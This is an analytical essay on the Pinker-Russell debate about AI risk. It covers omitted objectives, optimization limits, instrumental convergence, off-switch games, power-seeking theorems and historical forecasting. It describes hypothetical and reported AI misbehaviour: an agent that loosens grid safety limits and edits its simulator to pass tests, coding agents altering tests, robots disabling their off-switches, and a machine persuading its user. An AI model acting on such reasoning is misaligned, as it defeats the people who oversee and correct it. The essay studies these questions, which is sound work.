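The machine has two goals and balances them perfectly, as Pinker says an intelligent machine would. Its score rises at every step. The person's welfare also rises at first, because C started with more than its share, but it then falls to zero. Remembering more goods doesn't help unless the engineers remember all of them. If her welfare were the product of a hundred goods, leaving out one would still bring it down to zero.

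The result depends on the example's assumptions. If her welfare were the sum of the three amounts, she would have 90 whatever the machine did, and the omission would not harm her. If C came from a separate supply, the machine would have no reason to reduce it. An omission becomes disastrous only when the omitted good competes with the others for resources and those goods can't replace it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, at Russell's center at Berkeley, worked out the general case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, a machine's objective covers only some of the attributes of the world that a person cares about. They first prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute its objective omits will be at its minimum. If any were higher, the machine could trade a little of it for more of an attribute the objective includes, and so score better. They note that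 this isn't necessarily bad, since the minimum may be tolerable.

Their main theorem says when it must be bad. However low a level of welfare someone names, the machine will eventually push the person down to it or below, under these conditions:

- The person always prefers more of every attribute, but more of any attribute uses up limited resources.
- The machine's objective never changes, rewards more of each attribute it covers, and leaves out at least one.
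- The machine keeps going until its score is as high as possible, or keeps rising without limit if there is no highest score.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of feasible states that give the person at least a given level of welfare is compact, which here means closed and bounded.)
- At least one omitted attribute can fall very far before it reaches its minimum.

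The fourth condition usually holds when each extra unit is worth less than the one before, or takes more resources to produce. It fails in the harmless version of the example, where welfare is a plain sum and every unit costs the same. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a social media service whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but build only the first two into the objective because they are easier to measure. Welfare is a plain sum here too, but each attribute takes more resources to raise the higher it already is. Welfare rises for a while, levels off and then falls. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers choose.

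Russell had told Pinker that a machine would set omitted variables to extreme values "under fairly general algebraic conditions". The theorem improves on this by specifying such conditions, so a skeptic can now identify any that real machines don't meet. It doesn't show how many real machines meet them.

Remembering everything might not be enough, because designers can also give something the wrong weight. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a simple world in which reaching the real goal earns a large reward, followed by a very long wait before the agent can earn anything more. If the designers also attach a twentieth of that reward to a useful step along the way, an agent that maximizes its average reward will stay at that step forever, collecting the smaller reward repeatedly. The example is artificial, but misers make the same mistake when they value money for its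 own sake.

### Brakes, tests and limits

The table also supports the skeptics' best reply. If the machine had stopped after its first shift of resources, the person would have gained 7,000 and lost nothing. Real machines usually do stop at some point, because they run out of time or computing power, their owners limit what they can access, or engineers switch them off when the results look strange.

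Later work by proponents supports this. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study machines with a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes, such as whether a cancer is gone, and not on the actions that led to them. Under their conditions, a capable enough machine with almost any such objective will cause a catastrophe. But they prove that a suitable limit on the machine's optimization can leave people better off than they were without the machine, even if its designers have told it very little about what they want. They call this Goldilocks' Law.

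Developers already impose limits of this kind. Marklund and colleagues mention two: keeping a language model close to its original behavior during further training, and stopping that training early. They add that companies usually deploy their systems with frozen parameters, so the deployed system isn't explicitly optimizing an outcome objective, although some researchers worry that it might behave as if it were. This concession means that much of today's AI fits the standard model less neatly than Russell's argument suggests.

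Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two ways to avoid the problem in their theorem. The first is for the machine to keep every attribute omitted from its objective unchanged, so that any increase in its score benefits the person. They admit that this is hard, since nobody has a list of the omitted attributes. The second is for people to monitor the machine and keep updating its objective. Pinker expects something similar of engineers, who he says keep a technology "constantly tweaked for efficacy and safety".

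But in the model, tweaking works only under demanding conditions. The machine must not waste resources, or it could destroy a great deal of something valuable for a tiny gain before anyone reacted. It must change the world slowly compared with how fast people respond. People must know which attributes matter most to them at that moment, and the machine must not interfere when they change its objective. An ordinary product such as a car easily meets all these conditions, but a system that acts faster than its operators can follow may not.

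In 2020, Pinker suggested to Russell that perhaps they both agreed nobody would actually give power to the machines in these thought experiments. Russell replied that Yann LeCun had told him on Facebook that only someone extremely stupid would put an incorrect objective into a powerful system and deploy it worldwide. When Russell asked about optimizing for clicks, LeCun said that Facebook had given that up years ago because "it was the incorrect objective".

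The example refutes LeCun's claim as Russell reports it. It also helps Pinker, because Facebook noticed the problem and changed the objective, and the recommendation system couldn't stop the change. The example shows that clever companies deploy bad objectives on a huge scale, but not that they would do so with a machine they believed could kill everyone.

Russell's other example was the fossil fuel industry, which the computer scientist Danny Hillis had suggested viewing as a machine that maximizes profit and ignores the damage it does. Pinker's simpler explanation was that people like energy and "no one has had to pay for the external damage they do". He was probably right, but his explanation also describes something valuable being left out of the price. Companies also kept drilling through decades of warnings about the damage, so the problem wasn't a misunderstanding.

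Pinker is right that engineers test things, but Russell doubted that tests could establish much about a system more capable than its testers. He pointed out that Intel had tried billions of calculations on its Pentium chip and still missed an error in division (he mistakenly said multiplication). To test a superintelligent machine properly, he argued, engineers would have to simulate everything it might do to the world. Pinker answered that the world's complexity would also stop the machine from becoming superintelligent, since it couldn't predict the world either. That is a strong argument against an all-knowing machine but a weaker one against a machine that predicts people somewhat better than they predict it, which could be enough to cause serious trouble.

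Marklund and colleagues give a much less exotic example than paperclips. An electricity company asks a coding agent to maintain the software that runs its grid, and rewards it for having few outages and for passing regular simulation tests. Most outages happen because safety equipment shuts down part of the grid when a sensor reading gets too high. The agent therefore raises the limits, which makes a blackout more likely, and edits the simulator so that its code keeps passing. The case is hypothetical, but it would be hard to call the company moronic, since it gave the agent an objective with more than one part and tested the system.

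Companies also have a reason to loosen the limits. Marklund and colleagues point out that objectives based on outcomes are attractive because a designer can reward a machine for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. A machine that stays close to what people already know how to do is safer but less useful. Pinker prefers tools for specific problems, and much of the danger would disappear if every developer agreed with him. But he needs developers to hold back even when a less restricted system would earn them more, and the only reason he gives to expect this is that the alternative would be foolish.

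### Do language models prove Pinker right?

Marklund and colleagues also estimate that designers would have to give a machine at least *D*/*p* bits of information about their preferences to make it safe. *p* is a capable machine's chance of bringing about the easiest outcome it could aim for, averaged over the circumstances it might face. *D* measures the gap between the result the designers would accept and the result the machine would achieve with an arbitrary objective.

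Dividing by *p* makes the number enormous. Designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so they need a long list of acceptable alternatives. If each outcome has a one in a million chance of being achievable, the machine will go through about a million entries on average before it finds one it can reach. For the coding agent, describing even one outcome in full might take terabytes.

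This depends on the very strong assumption that the machine can't infer anything about how much people value one outcome from how much they value another. Real preferences are related, so anyone who learns that people don't want their town flooded can guess what they think about flooding the next town. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which the machine can generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them, and they argue that the number would probably still be huge. But generalizing from a few remarks to a great many new cases is what Pinker means by interpreting a speaker's intentions, so their theorem mostly assumes that the machine lacks the ability he relies on.

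Language models, the programs behind modern chatbots, have this ability to a degree that neither man seemed to expect in 2020. Pinker complained then that if you asked a digital assistant for nearby fast food restaurants other than McDonald's, it would list McDonald's restaurants. He took this as a sign that deep learning had already reached its limits. Modern chatbots handle such requests easily, so his prediction that intelligent machines would understand what people mean looks more plausible than it did, although the machines learned to do this by a method he considered shallow.

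Russell's example of the color of the sky looks weaker. A chatbot asked whether to turn the sky orange with pink stripes can explain why people would object, even if no one has listed the sky's color as something people care about.

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett made a careful version of this argument on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum. He thought GPT-4 could already judge fairly well which outcomes people would find acceptable. Developers might be able to build such judgments into a machine's objective, so specifying human values looked easier than Yudkowsky's institute had led people to expect. Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected a capable machine to understand human values, and that the difficulty was getting it to act on them. Barnett had anticipated this reply. He claimed that people now had something close to a description of their values that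 they could use, which is more than a machine having its own understanding of them.

Barnett is right that this is progress, and proponents shouldn't treat it as irrelevant. A good description of human values helps anyone trying to build a machine that follows them. It also weakens the argument that every list of values must leave something out, since developers no longer have to write the list by hand.

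But the description still has to control what the machine does. If developers train a powerful system to get high scores from a language model that judges its plans, the system may find plans that the judge wrongly scores highly, and searching harder will turn up more of them. Marklund and colleagues say their results cover objectives learned from human feedback or derived from a written constitution, a set of principles for the machine to follow. They also mention coding agents that altered tests to pass them, which an agent can do even if it fully understands what the tests are for.

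Marklund and colleagues cite Mitchell's 2024 talk "Debunking the 'Dumb Superintelligence' Myth" and a 2023 essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, "AI Is Easy to Control", as examples of how much researchers still disagree. Belrose and Pope emphasize how much control developers have during training, when they can inspect and adjust every number in the system. On this view, developers can train a machine to act on what people mean as well as to understand it, and doing so might not require a breakthrough.

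This argument is better than Pinker's because it gives a reason to expect the machine to care. Proponents reply that knowing isn't caring, which shows that a machine could understand people perfectly and still harm them, but not that machines trained by ordinary methods will be like that.

### The premises each side still needs

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, so proponents need three further premises to get a forecast from it. The first is that developers will build systems that search hard for the best outcome under an objective that is wrong in some important way. The second is that the goods the objective leaves out compete with the ones it covers, as clean rivers compete with cheap manufacturing. The third is that the damage will become severe before people correct it. Russell made a good case for the second. The first and third depend on what companies do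 and how their systems behave, so arguments about the meaning of intelligence can't settle them.

Skeptics can resist this argument in several ways, but each depends on a further claim. Mitchell has to show that general intelligence brings decent values with it, not just values of some kind. Brooks needs a reason why a machine that understands the harm it causes would stop, and Russell later granted that there was a useful clue in this idea. Belrose and Pope need training to work on systems more capable than any trained so far. Pinker needs developers to keep their machines limited, or to notice mistakes and fix them in time. Fixing them requires a machine that lets people change its objective.

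## Would a machine resist being switched off?

People may be unable to correct a machine's bad objective if the machine resists. Proponents think a capable machine may resist, because it would do worse at its present objective if somebody switched it off or rewrote its goal. Many skeptics found this baffling, because they saw no reason to expect a computer to fear death when nobody builds that fear into it.

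### Phones, bees and elephants

In the conversation that the Future of Life Institute published in 2020, Pinker gave two examples to show why he thought this reasoning was fallacious. His iPhone, he said, does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet or letting its battery run down, and a bee dies when it stings someone because it evolved to serve the colony. Engineers could make a phone that whined and refused orders as its power ran low, he said, but "we wouldn't buy one". He had already written in Popular Science that a designed machine could just as easily think like the shmoos, comic-strip creatures so generous that they barbecue themselves for people to eat.

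LeCun and Zador made a similar case in *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019. They wrote that "intelligence and survival are decoupled" in AI systems because these systems never went through natural selection. They compared intelligence to horns, which help an animal win fights without making it want to dominate others. They also cited orangutans, which are clever and live mostly alone, and female Asian elephants, which cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy.

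These points are a good answer to anyone who thinks intelligence brings a wish to rule, which is the idea behind Pinker's "alpha-male" remark, but they don't answer the argument about instrumental goals. An iPhone doesn't plan, so it can't work out that falling into a toilet would interfere with later calls, and it doesn't resist. The bee does have something like a goal, and its behavior fits the proponents' view quite well. It gives up its life when that helps the colony and otherwise avoids being eaten. Pinker was right that survival isn't part of the definition of intelligence, but proponents need only the weaker claim that survival usually helps an agent achieve its goals.

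### Chess and coffee

Omohundro (2008) chose a chess-playing robot as his example because it sounds harmless. He expected it to resist being turned off, break into other machines, and copy itself. In the text of his talk, *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he explained that the previous speaker had discussed military robots and had suggested that some listeners might prefer to hear about chess machines.

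Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) makes the argument with a chess player that can't play when it is turned off. He wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this, but that people at some of his lectures had stood up and screamed at him. Russell's version is that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, was still making the same argument in 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), which is skeptical of the argument.

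Omohundro described what happens if designers take no precautions. A skeptic can therefore accept his whole argument and reply that designers will take precautions, which is roughly what LeCun did when the two sides met.

### The debate on Facebook

LeCun posted the *Terminator* article on his Facebook page, and a reader named Elliot Olds objected that survival and power are useful for almost any goal. Russell joined in, followed by Zador and by Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton. The Next Web (2019) reported on the exchange on 10 October, and a LessWrong user preserved the text as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

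Russell gave a small formal example, a Markov decision process. This is a standard mathematical description of an agent moving from state to state, in which each result of an action has a probability and some results bring a reward. His agent gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A "human" has some chance, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell wrote that the agent "will necessarily press that button", without any hatred, desire for power or survival instinct, and that this was "a simple mathematical observation".

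Here is the calculation with invented numbers for a gentler robot, one that can disable its own off switch but can't hurt its owner. Fetching the coffee is worth 1. There is a 0.2 chance that the owner will switch the robot off on the way, and disabling the switch takes time and effort worth 0.01. Leaving the switch alone has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, while disabling it first has an expected value of 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. The robot therefore disables the switch, even though survival isn't part of its objective. The other rows of the table change one assumption at a time.

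| Situation | Leave the switch alone | Disable it first |
|---|---|---|
| The basic case | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| The owner has only a 0.005 chance of using the switch | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| Tampering carries a 30 percent chance that somebody destroys the robot | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| The designers subtract 0.5 for tampering | 0.80 | 0.49 |

In the second row, the robot leaves the switch alone because the danger is too small to be worth the effort. Russell could say "however small" only because using the button in his example took no effort. He overstated the point in an earlier *Vanity Fair* interview, when he said that a coffee robot would kill anyone who threatened it because "any risk to the coffee has to be countered". The robot would counter a risk only if doing so was worth the effort.

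Zador's objection corresponds to the third row. He asked who had decided that killing the human was the best solution, since people would retaliate or build protector robots. He added that an all-powerful robot could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch and spare everyone. Russell pointed out that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he was trying to prevent. Zador had good reason to doubt that killing people would usually be the best plan, but he had also accepted, apparently without noticing, that a powerful robot might protect its off switch.

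### LeCun's brakes

The last row of the table gives LeCun's reply. He wrote that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms. Cars without brakes would also kill people, he argued, but nobody builds them. He also argued that a robot has no further use for self-preservation once it has delivered the coffee, and that its designers can add new terms to its objective when it misbehaves, much as societies pass new laws. Even a superintelligent machine, he added, has a body or a building that somebody can attack, and a second machine built only to stop the first would always win if it had similar computing power.

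He was right that one extra term reverses the result in the toy example. Researchers had also found less crude safeguards by then. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes learning programs that don't learn to prevent interruptions, because their designers have made them indifferent to whether one happens. It adds that some ordinary methods have a similar effect by accident. An agent that uses Q-learning, a common way of learning from rewards, behaves as if it will always be able to act as well as possible, so it effectively ignores the chance that someone will change its software. Unlike Russell's robot, plenty of AI doesn't plan ahead with an accurate picture of its own shutdown.

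But a safeguard term has to cover every way of defeating the switch. In Russell's *Human Compatible*, the logician Moshe Vardi proposes telling the robot to fetch the coffee "while not disabling your off-switch". The robot could obey and still keep people from reaching the switch by surrounding it with a moat full of piranhas. Russell calls this the loophole principle: if a sufficiently intelligent machine has an incentive to bring something about, people generally won't be able to write prohibitions that stop it from doing that or something equivalent. He compares such prohibitions to tax law, where governments have been trying to close loopholes for thousands of years. In the example, if the penalty of 0.5 covers cutting the wire but not locking the owner out of the kitchen, the robot can lock the door and bring its score back to 0.99.

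LeCun is right that a machine has no reason to preserve itself once its task is finished, but some tasks, such as running a power grid, don't finish. His suggestion to add terms to the objective later is sensible, and it works as long as the machine doesn't prevent it. If the machine predicts that the new terms would lower its score on its current objective, it has the same reason to prevent the change as to disable the switch. LeCun replied that people can physically modify a machine's firmware, which is true if they can still reach the machine. On the policing machine, Bengio pointed out that networks trained to judge other networks tend to be biased, and that optimizing against a fixed judge doesn't work.

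Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, asked why anyone would build machines that don't share human values. "That's what we are doing, all the time," Russell answered, giving social media and fossil fuel companies as examples. He later argued that nobody needs to know how a future machine will achieve its objective to see that a better optimizer would be a problem. In his best point of the debate, LeCun replied that essentially no existing AI system was autonomous, because developers train a system in advance to score well, and it then carries out its task "with no regards to the objective". Russell's argument is fair for machines built on the standard model, but it doesn't establish whether future machines will be built that way.

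By the end, they agreed on more than the insults suggested. LeCun thought they agreed that nobody can predict all the effects of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objective and must do so when something goes wrong. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a powerful machine whose objective had "(somehow)" become unmodifiable. The coffee example describes one way this could happen, since a machine that plans ahead can have a reason to prevent changes to its objective.

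Bengio's position was between Russell's and that of LeCun and Zador. He thought it reasonable to expect, but not certain, that researchers would eventually learn how to give machines the right values. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success, while Russell would not. He liked Russell's idea of making machines uncertain about what people want. He also worried that a single greedy or foolish person might release a dangerous AI on purpose, a risk the others had hardly discussed, and he noted that this wouldn't require superintelligence.

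### How many goals favor staying on?

The coffee example covers one goal in one very small world. Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, wanted to know how general the result was. Suppose a machine can accept shutdown, which leads to a single outcome, or stay on and choose among four others. If the reward for each of the five outcomes is drawn at random from the same distribution, shutdown has a one-in-five chance of being the best. A machine that always picks the best outcome will therefore stay on under most reward functions, because staying on gives it more outcomes to choose from.

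In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Turner and his colleagues proved theorems of this kind for finite Markov decision processes. They measure power roughly by how well an agent could do from its current position, averaged over a range of possible goals. They describe conditions under which the best plan for most reward functions keeps options open and avoids shutdown. This isn't true by definition, since an appendix gives examples in which the action that brings more power is less likely to be the best one because seeking power can be a detour.

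The theorems assume a machine that always finds the best plan, which no real machine does. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops that assumption and extends the result to many imperfect ways of making decisions, as long as changing some parameter, such as the goal, can redirect the decision from one outcome to another. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner predicted that trained systems would tend to seek power for most settings of the reward, but only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on".

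Skeptics could also object that counting possible goals doesn't predict which goals machines will have, because engineers don't choose goals at random. A company that wants a machine to accept shutdown will look for a goal that allows it. The theorems are better evidence against Pinker's claim that a designed machine could "just as easily" be a shmoo, an altruist that sacrifices itself. If Turner's conditions hold, most goals won't produce such a machine, so designers have to aim for one that will.

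### The off-switch game

Russell's own proposal was a machine that is meant to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which he co-wrote, describes a robot of this kind that has a plan. It can carry out the plan without asking, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off.

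In an example from *Human Compatible*, a robot called Robbie is thinking of booking an expensive hotel for his owner, Harriet. He doesn't know how much she would like it, and he considers every value between −40 and +60 equally likely. The philosopher Neth works through the same numbers in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025).

If Robbie books at once, the average value is +10, the midpoint of the range, which beats the 0 he would get by doing nothing. If he asks Harriet first, there is a 60 percent chance that she would like the hotel and let him go ahead, for an average value of +30, and a 40 percent chance that she would stop him, for a value of 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18. This is 8 more than booking at once, because asking avoids the 40 percent of cases in which Harriet would dislike the hotel, where the value averages −20 (0.4 × 20 = 8).

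Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general. If the person always approves good plans and stops bad ones, the robot never expects to do worse by leaving the switch alone. If it also thinks its plan could turn out either good or bad, it expects to do better. The coffee robot treats shutdown only as a loss, whereas Robbie treats Harriet's hand on the switch as evidence that he was about to do something she wouldn't like, which he wants to avoid.

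The proof depends on Harriet's choice being informative. If she decided by tossing a coin, asking her would be worth only 5 on average, and Robbie would do better to book the hotel, which is worth 10. The model also starts with a robot that has the purpose of serving Harriet. Many proponents consider giving a machine that purpose the hard part, and the game doesn't explain how to train one to have it.

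### A confident machine

Neth also considers a more confident Robbie, who thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and +90 to Harriet. Booking at once is now worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Robbie still gains by asking, as the theorem implies, but only half a point. If the interruption loses Harriet more than half a point, he won't ask.

Human error matters even more. Suppose Harriet sometimes gives the wrong answer, rejecting a hotel she would like or approving one she wouldn't. Neth calculates that the confident Robbie will stop asking her if she errs more than about 1.2 percent of the time. The same calculation gives about 31 percent for the first Robbie. The surer a machine is of what people want, the fewer mistakes they can make before it stops leaving the decision to them.

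Russell accepts much of this. He writes that Robbie should be less willing to defer to someone who acts against her own interests, and that a self-driving car shouldn't let a naughty two-year-old switch it off in the middle of the freeway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point with a toddler on the way to preschool. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) concludes that the robot needs a fine balance of uncertainty, since a robot that is too sure of what an irrational person wants has less reason to let that person stop it.

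It's hard to object to a car that ignores its off switch when the passenger is a toddler. But the car decides for itself that the passenger is a toddler, and a superintelligent machine might conclude much the same about adults. It would then ignore the switch in the situation the gorilla problem is about.

A machine could also become less deferential as it learns. Russell says this is harmless if Robbie eventually learns what Harriet really wants, since she will then have no reason to stop him. But if Robbie has ruled out the truth in advance, he can become certain of something false. Suppose he is sure that Harriet values a paperclip at between 25 and 75 cents, but she actually values it at 12. He will settle on 25, stop asking, and become like the old machines with fixed objectives. Russell advises against ruling out any preference that is logically possible, but admits that he knows of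 no working machine that follows this advice.

### Critics who share the worry

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people working on AI safety. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, pointed out that a programmer's mistake in describing the possible goals can remove the machine's reason to obey a shutdown command. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the theory behind the off-switch game.) This is a serious weakness because people want an off switch mainly for cases in which somebody has made a mistake. Carey wanted guarantees that depend on one small module, which engineers could check thoroughly, instead of on everything the machine believes about human values. In *Human Control* (2023), he and Tom Everitt listed conditions under which such a machine does obey, including that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the machine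 knows whatever the person has observed.

Russell himself helped to weaken the result. *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, drops the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows. Without that assumption, even a machine that is helping perfectly may act without giving the human a chance to switch it off. For instance, Robbie may have learned that every other hotel in town is full. If he can't tell Harriet in time, she may refuse the expensive one and have nowhere to sleep, so a loyal Robbie books it without asking. Machines will often know things that their operators don't, so private information is a bigger practical problem than the case of toddlers.

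Neth questions more basic assumptions. The proof treats asking as a kind of learning and relies on I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a rational decision-maker expect to do worse. The theorem assumes an agent that maximizes its average result and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. But an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can rationally refuse free information. Perfect updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a realistic machine should allow for its own errors.

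Even a machine that values information may not defer. Robbie may want to hear Harriet's opinion without letting her decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) mentions a related problem, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had raised themselves. If a machine can get the same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable its switch, look up the answer, and only then decide.

Russell told Pinker in 2020 that his own design had failure modes. One is that, because human preferences can change, a machine might learn to change them. The robot Robbie could persuade its user, Harriet, to like expensive hotels, which would make her easier to please and remove the risk that she might say no.

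### Obedience without doubt

Recent work partly defends the off-switch game. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that a robot facing a fully rational person never disables its switch. If the person makes mistakes, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not.

Other researchers have looked for designs that don't depend on doubt. An obvious design rewards the machine for accepting shutdown, but if the reward is worth more than the coffee, the robot has a reason to frighten its owner into pressing the switch. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) therefore requires that the machine neither block its shutdown nor cause it, and that it still do useful work in the meantime. Nate Soares and colleagues at Yudkowsky's institute had struggled with the same problem in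 2015, and could at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a newer attempt by Aran Nayebi, who ranks a machine's goals so that no amount of success at a lower goal can make up for failure at a higher one. Nayebi proves that such a machine meets formal criteria for accepting correction, even if it is sure of what people want. His design is close to what LeCun meant by brakes, and specifying it took a good deal of mathematics. Engineers would still have to define obedience without leaving loopholes.

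According to *The Veto Variable*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that developers could plausibly train a machine to stay willing to accept correction by rewarding deference and penalizing attempts to avoid shutdown. That result would vindicate much of LeCun's optimism, but Christiano's suggestion is a prediction about the effects of training, and no theorem about Robbie can confirm it.

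## What history says about worrying early

Proponents wanted researchers to start on problems such as the off switch decades before anyone could build a machine that made them urgent. Many skeptics thought this was too soon, and Pinker thought the worrying itself did harm. No superintelligent machine existed to test either view, so both camps turned to history, sometimes drawing opposite lessons from the same events.

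### Overpopulation on Mars

In 2015 Andrew Ng, who then led AI research at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared the fear of dangerous superintelligence to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". The joke implies that the problem is very distant and that nobody is doing anything to bring it about.

Russell disputed both points in his magazine article. He wrote that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a solution, because nobody could say how long the work would take. He also pointed out that people were already devoting huge resources to making AI more capable. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, drink or eat there.

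The asteroid example is a good answer to the claim that a distant problem can wait. Suppose that making advanced AI safe takes 30 years of research, and that the AI will probably arrive around 2090 but has a one in ten chance of arriving by 2050. The research could start as late as 2060 if it only had to be ready for the most likely date, but it should have started in 2020 to be ready for the early one. Russell could therefore expect superintelligence later than most of his colleagues did and still think the work urgent.

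Unlike astronomers who have spotted an asteroid, people who worked on AI safety before 2019 didn't know what kind of machine they were preparing for. Much of their theory describes idealized planners that today's language models resemble only loosely. Ng could fairly say that some of this effort was misdirected because it began too soon.

The milder skeptics had more specific doubts about timing. Melanie Mitchell's book quoted Etzioni's advice on estimating how far off human-level AI was, which was to take your estimate, double it, triple it and quadruple it. Marcus and Davis pointed out that the programs of 2019 couldn't read a children's story and answer questions about what it left unsaid. Lee listed abilities that machines still lacked, such as common sense and learning from a few examples, and thought these would take further breakthroughs. They all had good evidence about existing systems,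 but none of them showed that human-level AI was so far off that early work would be useless, which is what "too soon to worry" requires.

### Moonshine

Russell's favorite example of a mistaken expert is Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day. On 11 September 1933, Rutherford told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech the next morning and thought of the nuclear chain reaction while out on a walk. In this reaction, a neutron breaks up a nucleus and releases more neutrons, which break up more nuclei. As Russell tells it in *Human Compatible*, the problem went from impossible to essentially solved in less than a day.

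"Solved" overstates what Szilard had done, since he didn't know of any element that would sustain a chain reaction and spent years looking at the wrong ones. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence for uranium fission in December 1938, and the first reactor ran in December 1942. The reactor came nine years after Szilard's idea and depended on a discovery that nobody could have scheduled, but that is still very fast for something Rutherford had called moonshine.

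The story refutes anyone who treats an eminent scientist's dismissal as proof of safety. It can't show how often such dismissals are wrong, because people remember this one for how quickly it failed. AI has its own history of mistakes in the other direction:

- Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.
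- Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.
- I. J. Good, whose intelligence explosion proponents still cite, thought in 1965 that somebody would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century.

A few anecdotes on each side don't establish an error rate. In a conversation that the Future of Life Institute published in 2020, Pinker cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that even the best forecasters do little better than chance when predicting events about five years away. Pinker rightly took this as a reason for modesty about AI. It counts as much against skeptics who are sure that general intelligence is far away as against proponents who name a year.

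Szilard's later actions are more useful to a skeptic than Ng's joke. He assigned a patent on the chain reaction to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and in early 1939 he asked other physicists not to publish their results, though a group in Paris published anyway. Later that year, fearing a German bomb, he helped Albert Einstein write the letter that alerted President Roosevelt, and the American bomb project grew out of the government's response. Germany never came close to building a bomb. Szilard was right about the physics, but his early worry helped produce the weapon he feared. OpenAI's founders also set out to build advanced AI partly because they were worried about it.

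### The wall

Russell and Pinker both underestimated deep learning. Russell told the Future of Life Institute that he just smiled when people said they would surpass human intelligence by making deep learning systems a thousand times larger. He mocked the idea that such systems would learn complicated things, like how to write an email asking for a job, from billions or trillions of examples. He expected this method to "hit a wall". Pinker agreed, and wondered what people could mean by such a system curing cancer, since nobody could train it on 60 million other diseases and their cures.

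OpenAI had described GPT-3, a language model trained on hundreds of billions of words, less than three weeks before the episode came out. Its successors write job applications easily. In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. A year later, OpenAI's agents planned and carried out a break-in at another company.

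Marcus can reply, with some justification, that these systems are no longer deep learning alone, because they run code, use calculators and look things up. Russell did predict in 2020 that machines would understand language in a simplified sense within the decade, with help from other methods. But most of these systems' abilities still come from large neural networks, which got past obstacles that both men had thought would stop them.

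Much of the evidence on which Mitchell, Marcus and Davis, and Lee based their doubts has not held up since 2019. The record supports Russell's advice not to bet on an obstacle to progress, though he didn't follow it himself when he talked about deep learning. It doesn't settle when machines will match people at everything. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the forecast date for machines taking over every occupation was still 2098, so many experts expect to wait decades.

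### The culture of safety

Pinker's second reason for thinking early worry unnecessary was that engineers would deal with the dangers anyway. In his 2019 essay, he wrote that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents had fallen by more than 95 percent, and often by 99 percent, since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. Governments and engineers had studied the accident statistics and changed their rules and designs. He complained that people who fear AI write as if none of this had happened and engineers would suddenly hand control of the physical world to untested machines.

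Russell replied that a working culture of safety consists of people who point out how something could fail and then find ways to prevent it. He was doing this himself when he identified the standard model of AI as the failure to prevent. The history of cars supports him. The American government required seat belts in new cars from 1968, after Ralph Nader and other critics had campaigned for safer designs against resistance from carmakers. Critics like these helped bring about part of the improvement that Pinker celebrates.

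Pinker's complaint that human extinction isn't an ordinary engineering topic is a fair objection to the vaguer warnings. "Superintelligence might kill everyone" gives engineers much less to work on than a report that a particular valve sticks. But Russell had identified a specific design as the problem and proposed a different one.

Pinker's evidence also has a gap. Flying became safer because people could study each crash and redesign the next aircraft, but nobody could do that after an accident that ended humanity. His argument therefore works only if smaller failures come first and people act on them. Russell thought both were likely, which is one reason he didn't expect superintelligent AI to destroy us.

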